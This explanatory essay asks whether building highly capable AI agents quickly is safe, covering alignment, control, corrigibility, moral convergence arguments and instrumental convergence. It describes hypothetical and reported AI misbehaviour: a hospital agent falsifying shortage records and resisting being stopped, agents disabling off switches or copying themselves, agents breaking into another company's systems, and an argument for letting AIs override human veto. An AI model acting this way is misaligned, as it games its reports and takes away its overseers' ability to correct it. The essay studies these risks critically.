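# Whether building highly capable AI agents quickly is a safe strategy

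## What capability-first development means

Capability-first development is the strategy of making artificial intelligence as capable as possible, as soon as possible, in the expectation that good behaviour will come with capability or that developers will work out how to achieve it along the way. The dispute over this strategy is mainly about AI agents, which are systems that take a goal, choose steps toward it and carry them out with software tools. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and, once the user approves, complete the booking. Supporters of rapid development want far more capable agents working in medicine and science soon. Critics reply that developers cannot yet make an agent's goals reliable, and they expect each gain in capability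 to make a wrong goal more harmful.

The knowledge and freedom that make an agent useful can also make it hard to correct. Suppose a hospital puts an agent in charge of ordering drugs, with the goal that no ward runs out. At first the agent has only the stock list, and a pharmacist approves each order. This is safe but not very useful, since the pharmacist still does most of the thinking. The hospital then adds knowledge of suppliers, contracts and its own software, and lets the agent order without approval. Now the agent can find a substitute at night when a factory shuts down, but the pharmacist can no longer follow why it chose one supplier out of forty, and a mistaken order goes out before anyone reads it. Suppose also that the hospital judges success by the shortages in its database. An agent with knowledge of the database can get a perfect score by filling the shelves or by altering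 the records, and an instruction to stop would interfere with either.

In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this conflict for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. His two goals are to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems end up with most of the power, though nobody meant them to seek it, and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He thinks the core of the problem is that pursuing the benefits can reduce safety.

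### The basic terms

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whatever it is inclined to do. Propensity is how likely the system is to use a capability in a given way when nothing forces it to. The hospital agent's skill at editing database records is a capability, while how often it edits them to hide a shortage is a propensity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but concentrates on capabilities, partly because research on propensities remains sparse. The expectation that capable agents will behave well is a claim about propensity, but most of the measurements are of capability.

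Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without human approval of each step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment that implies nothing about consciousness. It also separates the freedom people grant a system from how reliably the system uses that freedom. An agent with broad permissions may do badly on long tasks, while a much more capable one may work under close supervision. The paper adds a third factor, access, which is the set of channels through which a system affects the world, such as a software tool or a person who acts on its advice. Access can change while everything else stays fixed. If a hospital restricts its agent to read-only access to a database, the agent can no longer alter the records directly, however skilled it is.

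Alignment means that a system pursues the objectives intended by the people it answers to. Control means that people can limit, correct or stop the system, whether or not it is aligned.

Two versions of the hospital agent show that alignment and control are different properties. The first is aligned because it pursues exactly what the pharmacists intend, and it would cancel any order on request. But it works from an old list of recalled drugs and buys a bad batch at night, when nobody is on duty to stop it, so nobody controls it during those hours. The second is misaligned because it pursues a clean shortage record rather than full shelves, but people control it through read-only access, a spending cap and a pharmacist who checks every order.

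Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient but not necessary for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and good safety measures might contain an unaligned one. An aligned system accepts correction, but somebody has to notice the error and correct it in time. The same researchers warn that whether safety measures suffice depends on how capable the system is, and that experts dispute whether any would suffice for a highly capable one.

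More knowledge fixes the obedient hospital agent, whose only problem is an outdated list, but it makes the misaligned one more dangerous, because an agent would need to know the accounting software and the pharmacist's habits to get around the cap. Much of the disagreement about how quickly to build capable agents is about whether future agents will be more like the first or the second.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who attempt them. Unlike control, which can rest on locks, monitoring and staff, corrigibility has to be in the agent. Carlsmith lists behaviours that would show an agent lacks it, including resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its own motives or abilities, manipulating the training process and trying to escape from its operating environment. If a corrigible agent has the wrong goal, its developers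 can still fix the problem, which is why many people who doubt that they can specify goals correctly care so much about corrigibility.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents now do a fair amount of work alone, but their success varies widely with the length and kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own laboratory, estimates the company's agents' success rate at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

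Autonomy has grown as well. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, too many for anyone to approve every step. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI's documented effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and grew faster after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

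Assessments from outside the AI laboratories are more modest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from real work at OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on benchmarks, both on the length of task agents can manage and on how fast that length is growing. If he is right, there is more time for alignment work than the steepest forecasts imply.

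METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks working with internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a developer's speed now depends partly on the agents it has already built, as well as on hiring people and buying chips.

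### Three choices inside one phrase

"Build capable agents quickly" runs together three decisions that a developer can make separately.

Capability-first development raises three questions. The first is whether to raise capability before knowing how to align the resulting system, or to hold capability back until the means of alignment and control exist. The second is how fast capability rises from year to year. The third is how much autonomy and access the systems get once they exist.

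An agent's autonomy need not depend on how capable it is or how quickly it was built. A laboratory could take a capability-first approach and build a very capable model at full speed, yet give it hardly any autonomy by using it only to propose proofs that mathematicians check. A shop could take years to build a simple customer-service agent and then give it full authority over refunds. Developing capability before alignment is also different from developing it quickly. An industry that halved its pace and spent the extra time on products would still put capability first, but at a later date, so slowing down helps alignment to the extent that somebody uses the time to work on it.

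The separation matters because people often treat an argument for one choice as an argument for all three. A doctor who wants new drugs soon has a reason to want capable systems, but not yet a reason to want systems that act without approval. Carlsmith names several ways to seek the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents: AI that does not act as an agent, agents with narrow or uneven abilities, and fast agents only somewhat better than people. He concedes that these routes may be slower or more expensive, which explains why the three choices tend to occur together in practice. Once a system works faster than its reviewers, they limit its output, and removing them is the cheapest way to increase it.

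### The main positions

People who put capability first accept gaps in alignment now because they expect more capable systems to close them or make them easier to close. People who put alignment first think developers should not take another step in capability until they can align and control the system it would produce. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. This condition is weaker because it restricts deployment but not building.

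A middle position is pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability gains so that alignment and control can keep up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, moved toward this position in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that he wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. OpenAI had begun shipping its new flagship model three days earlier, which illustrates that a developer's published position on pace can differ from its practice.

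The remaining position is not to build superintelligent agents at all, which Carlsmith calls avoiding the alignment problem. He distinguishes this from handling the problem, where people build the agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks or under severe restrictions, and from solving it, where people build the agents and can safely use their main abilities. Avoiding the problem doesn't have to mean giving up the benefits of these agents, since other kinds of AI might provide the same benefits. If it does, Carlsmith calls the result a costly non-failure, which he would accept if necessary.

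### The arguments for speed and the argument against it

Five arguments carry most of the case for building capable agents soon.

- Knowledge makes agents good: an agent that understands enough about the world and reasons well enough will come to act morally, a claim known as moral convergence.
- Alignment research needs capable systems, because researchers cannot study the failures of agents that do not exist, and because able agents could do part of the research.
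- Delay creates an overhang, a stock of idle chips and unexploited methods that lets capability jump further once someone uses it.
- Delay costs lives, since people die each year of diseases that capable agents might help to cure.
- A rival will build first, and a careful developer who waits may hand a careless one a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

These five arguments do not all support the same policy. Moral convergence, if true, would justify putting capability before alignment at any speed. The overhang argument favours starting early and moving steadily rather than as fast as possible. The argument from rivals concerns relative speed, so an agreement that slowed everyone equally would answer it. The research argument may even support a stopping point. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls the transition benefits of advanced AI, such as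 help with making the next generation of systems safe and with coordination between developers. He sees a case for aiming first for systems that are capable enough to provide these benefits but short of superintelligence. Hardly any of the five arguments supports giving AI agents more autonomy, unless human approval turns out to be what slows the work down.

The main argument against speed is that control weakens as capability grows. Sienicki and Sienicki express it as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

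G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. If capability rises faster than control, G grows.

The subtraction is shorthand. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. They also reject the rule that more capability means more danger, because much depends on the system's autonomy, access and safeguards. So a developer cannot use the formula to decide when to stop. But it does imply that anyone defending speed must show either that control will rise at least as fast as capability, perhaps with the agents' help, or that the agents will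 be safe even if people fail to control them.

Moral convergence is a claim of the latter sort. Its opponents accept the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Many also accept instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If they are right, a more capable agent with a wrong goal has more ways to stop people from correcting that goal, whereas moral convergence implies that the wrong goal should disappear as the agent learns.

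## Whether more knowledge makes an agent good

If wrong goals disappear as an agent learns, developers don't need to solve the problem of choosing its goals. They can equip it with as much capability and knowledge as possible and let it work out how to behave. The best case for this advice has three premises:

1. Some outcomes really are better than others, whatever anyone happens to want. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
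2. A mind that knows more and reasons better is more likely to discover which outcomes are better.
3. A mind that makes this discovery will act on it.

If all three are true, a sufficiently well-informed agent behaves well without supervision. Controlling it is then unnecessary and may do harm, because the people controlling it understand morality less well than the agent does and may have worse motives. For example, a pharmacist who overruled a wiser hospital agent would mostly replace good decisions with worse ones.

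A moral realist can easily accept that better reasoners discover more of the moral truth, just as they discover more of the truth about chemistry. It is harder to show that they will act on what they discover. A chemist can know exactly how a poison works without feeling any urge to use it or lock it away. The argument works only if moral facts, unlike chemical ones, motivate the people or agents who know them.

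### Yudkowsky's early case for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but in *Sites*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1996) told readers to get to the Singularity, the arrival of minds smarter than ours, as fast as possible. He called this the interim meaning of life. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role as becoming or creating its successors.

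He reconstructs his reasoning of 1997 in a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, and that possibility makes no difference to any choice. In symbols, let p be the probability that something matters and V(a) the value of an action a if something does:

Expected value of a = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a)

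The same p multiplies every action, so the ranking of actions depends only on V, however small p is. People should therefore act as if life has meaning. Since they have argued about that meaning for millennia without agreeing, they should build a superintelligence to find it. The young Yudkowsky answered the objection that the machine might wipe out humanity by saying that either wiping out humanity would be right, or nothing would be right and building the machine would be no worse than anything else.

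The arithmetic is correct, but it contains no information about V, so it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would choose actions with a high V. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, also objected that the choice between objective meaning and no meaning leaves out subjective goals, which have value only for the agent who holds them. Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day that he had separated his goal system from objective morality. The AI would assume that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This answers the objection but removes the link to morality, since an option can be most correct to the AI and terrible for everyone else.

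In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected bad goals to disappear because he treated moral questions as questions of truth and thought truths survive redesign better than falsehoods. An AI that rewrites itself many times will examine its goals many times. A goal with good reasons behind it will pass each examination, but an arbitrary goal has to fail only once to be lost for good. He gave an 85% chance that, at least for AIs that people could design, there is a point beyond which reasoned goals are certain to replace arbitrary ones. He also warned that trying to program arbitrary goals into such a system was incredibly dangerous, so in his view control would be harmful as well as unnecessary.

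The weakness is that an agent needs a standard to judge its goals by. If an AI decides whether to keep its goal of making paperclips by counting the paperclips each option would produce, it will always keep the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it usually has a reason to prevent changes to them.

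In a mailing-list exchange on posthuman mind control from the same period, one participant suggested that people who trusted superintelligence to find its own morality, and were happy to leave its intellect unfettered, should also accept a requirement that it begin with respect for human rights. That requirement would do no harm if moral convergence is true, and it may be the only protection if convergence is false. Another participant doubted that any starting goal would last, because an AI that reasons about its own goals will form new ones that can conflict with those its programmers supplied. But these new goals could displace good starting values as easily as bad ones.

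Yudkowsky had a separate reason to hurry. In a message on the purpose of AIs, he wrote that smarter minds should end human history before it turned ugly, for example through war with nanotechnology. He admitted that nobody knew what would follow, but thought it was probably better than leaving humans in charge until they blew themselves up. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity.

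By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was treating benevolence as something designers have to build into an AI. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits he is unsure of the order of events in his change of mind, and even of the year. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* explains his mistake. He had thought of "should" as a kind of force that would bind any mind that worked it out, and he had assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is also what people mean by "right". He also blames haste. He had felt entitled to go ahead on his best guess because so many lives were at stake, but he later wrote, "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding."

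### Other routes to moral convergence

The philosopher Peter Singer argues more cautiously that if beings with highly developed powers of reasoning are better able to take an impartial ethical view, then there is some reason to believe that superintelligent beings will do the most good they can, even if nobody makes a special effort to ensure it. This claim is conditional, and "some reason" is not enough to justify dropping other precautions. Beings that are able to take an impartial view also may not act on it, just as a judge who is better than most people at seeing both sides of a case may still take a bribe.

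Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* offers a stricter argument, which András Kornai later used as a starting point for work on AI morality. Any agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its purposes, whatever they are. Gewirth holds that it must therefore claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is weak. A chess program needs its pieces to win, but it claims no right to them, so it isn't being inconsistent when it takes its opponent's.

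Mark Waser offered another version in 2008, arguing that certain moralities are attractors in the space of moral systems, so an AI that starts under some mild constraints will tend toward them. Stuart Armstrong, a defender of the orthogonality thesis, lists this argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. How reassuring it is depends on whether developers can make real systems satisfy the constraints and whether the resulting moralities accommodate humans.

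Wolfhart Totschnig also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't conclude that superintelligence will be safe. He thinks a superintelligence will pursue a goal that makes sense given its understanding of the world and itself. He describes four possibilities, and only the first is moral convergence. If there are objective facts about what is right, the superintelligence will discover them and set its goals accordingly. If values come from evolution, its values will come from its own evolution and may differ greatly from ours. If all values are arbitrary, it might pick a goal arbitrarily, or become a nihilist and do nothing.

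A related idea called "universal instrumental values", which builds on instrumental convergence, circulated on the early LessWrong forum. One contributor, Roko, proposed turning the means that agents share, such as power, into final goals. Other members replied, with good reason, that this would produce an unfriendly AI. Even if agents converge on wanting power, that does not make them kind, and Roko's proposal would remove whatever purpose the power was meant to serve.

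### Campolo's argument

Michele Campolo has written the most detailed recent defence of moral convergence, the claim that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. Campolo calls the argument speculative, but it is worth following closely because it doesn't assume that the agent cares about morality at the start.

The agent can feel good and bad (a property called valence), can tell its own actions from things that happen to it, and acts partly on what it knows. Knowledge here means whatever results from experience and from reasoning about experience. The standard for acting morally is loose. The agent must take others' experiences into account with reasonable impartiality and avoid anything that almost everyone would recognise as very bad. It must do this because of its own judgment about what matters, so a small child who behaves well only because she can't bear to see her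 parents upset doesn't meet the standard.

Campolo then argues that such an agent will become rational. Good feelings reinforce the actions that lead to them. Since true beliefs usually help an agent get what feels good, learning reinforces reliable ways of forming beliefs and the habit of acting on those beliefs. The exception is an agent that someone deliberately rewards for false beliefs, but Campolo thinks nobody is likely to build one.

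This step is plausible, but the rationality it produces is skill at getting results. Accurate beliefs also help a fraudster, including beliefs about what frightens his victims. So far, the argument has described an agent that becomes more capable, and it gives no reason to expect one final goal over another.

The move to morality depends on a thought experiment. Suppose you learn that you will soon suffer badly unless you press a button. You feel no fear while you decide, and you know you would not later consider the suffering worthwhile. You press it. Now suppose a stranger will suffer instead. If you do nothing, you will feel no guilt, sympathetic pain or sadistic pleasure, and you will face no consequences. Campolo hopes you still press it. In both cases you reason about suffering that nobody is feeling yet, and you conclude that pressing is better. Campolo infers that intense suffering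 seems important to a rational mind regardless of whose it is.

But the respondents are human. The instructions remove only what they would feel in the situation and can't remove the lasting concern for others that evolution and upbringing have given them. Someone may press the second button because of that concern, which is the kind of value whose origin is in dispute. Campolo concedes that the experiment proves nothing and claims only that it suggests a mechanism.

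Someone who knows he will suffer might not press even the first button. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone. But if the suffering is due on a Tuesday, he will not press the button beforehand to save himself, although he knows perfectly well what it will feel like. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Still, if a person can know about his own future pain without being motivated to prevent it, he can certainly know about a stranger's pain without being motivated to prevent it.

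Campolo anticipates that a rational agent might conclude that nothing matters. Campolo replies, as Yudkowsky did in 1997, that an agent that gives even a small probability to the moral view will act on it, because the nihilist view gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

Fabulich's objection applies here too. Suppose an agent gives the moral view a 1% chance, and on this view pressing the button is worth 100 units. Nihilism adds nothing to either option, so pressing has an expected value of 1, not pressing has a value of 0, and the agent presses. Now suppose that not pressing would produce some paperclips, which the agent's decision procedure scores at 5 units whether or not anything really matters. Not pressing now has the higher expected value, 5 to 1, because the agent's own goals still count in the calculation.

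Campolo replies that a very knowledgeable agent would see that its taste for paperclips is a bias it could edit. If it thinks its bias is better than others, it admits that biases can be compared, and people can then argue with it. If it thinks no bias is better, the mere possibility of a true morality should lead it to choose a moral bias. But the agent can keep its taste for paperclips without believing the taste is better in any sense, simply because keeping it will lead to more paperclips. Campolo's argument would persuade only agents that already want to do what matters. Many people do want this, which may be why the argument seems stronger when readers imagine themselves as the agent.

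### What the argument implies for actual systems

The argument applies to conscious agents that can feel pleasure and pain. Nobody knows how to build one deliberately, and Campolo follows the prevailing view that current AI systems aren't conscious. To extend the claim, Campolo supposes that some set of properties makes conscious agents respond to moral knowledge, and that other systems could have these properties without being conscious, but can't yet say what the properties are.

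Campolo excludes present language models from this class and calls them a perfect example of systems that more knowledge will not make moral. After only its initial training, a model continues a hateful text with more hate if its data contain such material. Further training makes it helpful, but the same techniques could make it say almost anything. So the most developed argument that knowledge makes agents good does not support scaling up the systems companies are building now.

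Campolo proposes an empirical test: the claim gains support if an AI without built-in moral instructions starts to act morally after it has learned enough, and loses support if many different AIs never do. The test will be hard to run on language models because their training text is full of moral instruction. A model that declined to hurt people might have worked out that suffering matters, or it might have learned to imitate people who refuse to hurt others.

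The argument also includes no estimate of how long an agent would take to become good. Campolo accepts that starting biases affect how easily an agent becomes good, and that one rewarded for selfishness may need more time, more experience or outside guidance. On this view, a conscious paperclip maker would eventually stop, once it knew enough about experience, its own fallibility and how to change its future behaviour. Until then it would be a capable agent with a bad goal. Building quickly would be safe only if agents acquired moral knowledge before dangerous skills, and nothing in the argument suggests that they will. Knowledge of computer security, for example, is much easier to test and reward than knowledge of what suffering is like.

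Campolo falls back on the weaker claim that at least some agents, including some humans, act morally because they understand that doing so matters. This is far more plausible, but developers would then have to find out which designs produce such agents and check that they had built one, which is a form of the alignment problem.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible in principle. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

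Armstrong grants that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, provided that the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeker, which pursues whatever reward signal it is given. AIXI is impossible to run, but if an agent like it had a goal G in the real world, it could try to design a smaller agent that can exist there and pursues G. If it could succeed, an intelligent agent with goal G is possible.

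Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also believe that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce a highly capable agent that pursues G, and that a human society with vast resources and a million years would fail to build one, even under threat of destruction. Finally, they must believe that a rich society that badly wanted G could not achieve it, which Armstrong says contradicts everything we know about human nature.

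For AI at roughly the human level, he points to the range of human motives. Saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions have all had human-level intelligence. He thinks that if developers can build human-level AI, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had. He also notes that some brilliant scientists have been humanitarian and others murderous. These examples are suggestive, but Bostrom observes that all human minds sit close together in the space of possible minds, so we can learn little from differences between scientists about minds far outside the human range. The same caution applies to Campolo's button.

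I find Armstrong's case against a guarantee of good goals convincing, but it doesn't show what developers are likely to build. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, and Armstrong says it matters to designers in practice mainly as a warning that intelligence isn't enough to ensure good goals. Someone could accept this and still think most of the agents people train will turn out decent. Tests of real models are more direct evidence about that than arguments about possible minds.

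### Whether moral knowledge motivates by itself

Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether knowing what is right leads an agent to do it. The philosopher David Hume held that belief never motivates anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them.

Many philosophers disagree with Hume. Some, called internalists, hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think that the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a wish to be good. The hard case for internalists is a well-informed but indifferent agent, such as a loan shark who can describe his customers' misery in detail and agrees that what he does is wrong, but doesn't care. An externalist can accept that he means it, while an internalist has to say that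 he doesn't really judge his conduct to be wrong and only knows that other people call it wrong.

The internalist reply keeps the link between moral judgment and action, but it makes moral judgment harder to acquire. If the loan shark can know everything useful about his customers without making a real moral judgment, an AI might be able to do the same. Internalists also usually claim only that moral judgment supplies some motivation, and Bostrom points out that an agent with other desires strong enough to override that motivation could still pursue any course of action.

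Campolo responds to the example of the indifferent agent by arguing that no human has had nearly enough knowledge. If the worst person you can think of spent a week living through the most terrible experiences humans have ever had, that person might behave differently afterward. But the week might work by giving the person a new horror of suffering, just as a bad car crash can leave someone afraid of driving. Campolo counts everything that comes from experience as knowledge, so a change in desire can be mistaken for a change in belief. If an AI needs such an experience to become good, somebody has to decide to give it one and check that it had the right effect.

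Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them. An agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Moral convergence among fully rational agents is therefore compatible with orthogonality for intelligent ones, because "fully rational" and "intelligent" mean different things.

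Developers measure and train the ability to complete tasks, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. If moral understanding requires more than that ability, developers who raise capability as fast as possible have no reason to expect their agents to acquire it.

### An agent that is right about morality but bad for people

Even if all three premises are true and the agent does what is objectively best, people might not survive. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to be ethical when he wrote *Singularity Analysis*, but he admitted there that he had no idea what "ethical" would turn out to mean, and that the ultimate good might involve taking humanity apart for its atoms. He thought people's fate depended largely on whether the new minds needed matter and whether they considered humans valuable. He wrote that "we're dead" if they needed matter and didn't value humans.

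The worry arises even under familiar moral theories. An impartial agent that wants as much happiness as possible might notice that the resources supporting one human could support thousands of happy digital minds. If it acted on this and its moral theory were correct, humans couldn't call that a mistake, though they may well want to stop it. Campolo raises a milder version, in which well-informed agents discover kinds of experience that humans can't have and consider them more important than human happiness or suffering. Campolo expects that such agents could explain their views and that some of the disagreement would fade.

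Agents might also settle on a morality that leaves out the weak. After long reflection, they could decide to be selfish but cooperate with anyone strong enough to be useful. They would then keep their bargains with each other, but humans with nothing to offer would have no protection.

Moral convergence would align an agent only with what is objectively good, which is a different target from what people intend. This is a problem for capability-first development, because its supporters usually promise benefits to people, such as cures for diseases.

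### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of this but argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs should examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. The pseudonymous writer expects them to be more virtuous than people, to understand hard problems better, and to decide fast enough when technology is changing rapidly.

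The case depends on how much good decisions are worth. Bentham's Bulldog compares a world run according to the right values, a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and a world that nobody steers by moral values. He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses imply that the unguided world has less than 1% of the best world's value. He expects humans to end up in the unguided world if they stay in charge, because few people choose their actions by asking what would do the most good, and past societies that felt sure of themselves tolerated terrible things.

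He sets demanding conditions for the transfer:

- There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other motives, from their conduct when they could misbehave or from inspection of their internal workings.
- They must be good at philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers and purpose-built tests could help to establish.
- Their values must be stable enough to rely on, but open to revision for good reasons.
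- They must be far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions, and they must first succeed at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

The philosophical condition seems the hardest to check. When an AI reaches a moral conclusion that nobody shares, people may be unable to tell whether it is an insight or an error. An AI that learned philosophy from human approval may also have learned to persuade. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects but thinks the odds of eventual success are decent.

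He answers the worry that a correct morality might be bad for people by proposing that humans keep the solar system while AIs direct the resources of distant space, which most people care little about. He thinks this would satisfy most people as long as the AIs did nothing too horrible elsewhere. But the deal lasts only if the AIs keep it even after concluding that they could do more good by breaking it. That requires trustworthiness, which better moral reasoning might not produce.

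He suggests requiring AIs from several developers to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion, to keep any company or government from building an AI that favors its builder's interests. This would help against deliberate bias, but less against errors the systems share because their developers used similar data and methods. He would also like an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process. That requires AIs corrigible enough to return power even when they are convinced humans will use it badly. A strong moral motive can make them less willing to do so, since an agent that is sure it is right has a reason to refuse.

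Others might prefer humans to keep the final say and take advice from AIs. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this temporarily but not permanently, and compares the arrangement to letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison doesn't fit politics, because people there disagree about the goal, while chess players agree on it. A political veto also protects people whose interests the more capable decision-maker has left out.

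Some writers on AI strategy want to build AIs that stay correctable and follow human intentions, with moral reflection only as a backup. They would give the AIs a moral education in case control fails, but they admit that this education might make the AIs less obedient.

Even if the case for handoff succeeds, it gives little support to speed. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand over decisions and hardly about when, and that in 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. He does worry that short-term efforts to prevent a handoff could stop it from ever happening. But if the best future is worth a hundred times more than an unguided one, taking some years to check an AI's motives is a small sacrifice. His point about fast decisions depends on technology already moving too fast for people, and a slower pace would reduce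 that problem. He wants to accelerate AI's ability to help with large strategic questions in particular, so that people have wise advice when they face the critical decisions.

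## Why capable agents are harder to control

People can easily switch off a system that has no way to interfere. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, doesn't know that it can be shut down and couldn't prevent it even if it did, so people alone decide whether it stops. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero with an agent that knows about its off switch and can disable it, copy itself to another server or talk its operators out of pressing it. Whether that agent stops depends partly on its own goals. A gain in capability can therefore remove a safeguard even if the agent's goals don't change.

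This matters only if a capable agent would have some reason to resist.

### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to preserve themselves, keep their present goals and gather resources, whatever their designers built them for. A paperclip-making system will protect itself if it predicts that the world would contain fewer paperclips without it, even if nobody programmed it to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

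Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It also applies to the hospital's drug-ordering agent, which would have a reason to avoid shutdown simply because wards run out of drugs more often when nobody places orders.

Some people doubted that such agents would be dangerous. Waser argued that cooperation and trade are also useful means to an agent's goals, so intelligent systems should become ethical. The physicist Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines these claims with a mathematical model.

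The model divides the universe into regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values and chooses the plan with the highest total. Resources from one region can pay for actions in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

- If the agent doesn't care about a region and can take resources from it in a way that pays for itself, at least one of its best plans takes them.
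- If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans take resources from the region.
- This remains true when the agent does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The paper illustrates this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently but yields a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight. Suppose people live in a region with weight 1 and another region has weight 3. The agent loses 1 by burning a 1 where people live and gains 3 by using the energy to make a 1 in the other region, a net gain of 2. If the people's region has weight 0 and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns practically everything in it.

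In this model, an agent that doesn't care about people trades with them only while trade yields more than force. Waser's argument may therefore hold for an agent about as strong as the humans it deals with but fail for one with a decisive strategic advantage. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, but the stronger agent can do more without being stopped.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. The agent finds the best plan however hard the calculation is. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's survival only crudely.

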